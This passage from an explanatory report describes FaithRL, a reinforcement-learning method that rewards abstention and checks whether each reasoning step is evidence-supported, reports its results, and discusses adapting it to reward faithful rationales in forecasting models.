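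*FaithRL* combines an outcome reward with a check on each step. Like the medical study, it deals with a task other than forecasting. Its models answer questions that require several facts from a set of documents, such as where the director of a film was born.

The outcome part of the reward is positive for right answers, negative for wrong ones and zero for "I don't know". The amounts depend on the model's record before training. If it was right 60% of the time and gave false answers 25% of the time, a right answer scores +0.25 and a wrong one scores −0.60. Guessing then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model has more than about a 71% chance of being right (0.60 ÷ 0.85).

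A verifier then checks whether each step uses only the evidence needed for the answer. When an attempt does better than average, its supported steps get full credit and its unsupported steps get less. When an attempt does worse, its unsupported steps get the full penalty and its supported steps get a smaller one. This reduces the reward for lucky guesses and the penalty for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

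Gui and colleagues report that false answers were 4.7 percentage points less common than with earlier outcome-based methods, and right answers were 1.6 points more common. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kind of task used in training, but by only 6.5% on other tasks.

This method would be hard to transfer to forecasting. The verifier needs a list of the facts a question requires, and nobody has one for Norland's budget on 1 December. The answer keys in *WorldReasoner* come closest, but they include events from after the forecast date. A verifier could still check whether each cited fact appears in the search results, which would cover grounding.

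Despite its name, *FaithRL* doesn't reward a match between the stated reasons and the real ones, because a supported step may still have had no effect on the answer. To reward that match in a forecaster, a developer could use the test with and without market prices during training and give a bonus to rationales that cite the price when it moved the forecast. This would at least double the number of runs, and nobody appears to have trained a forecaster this way.
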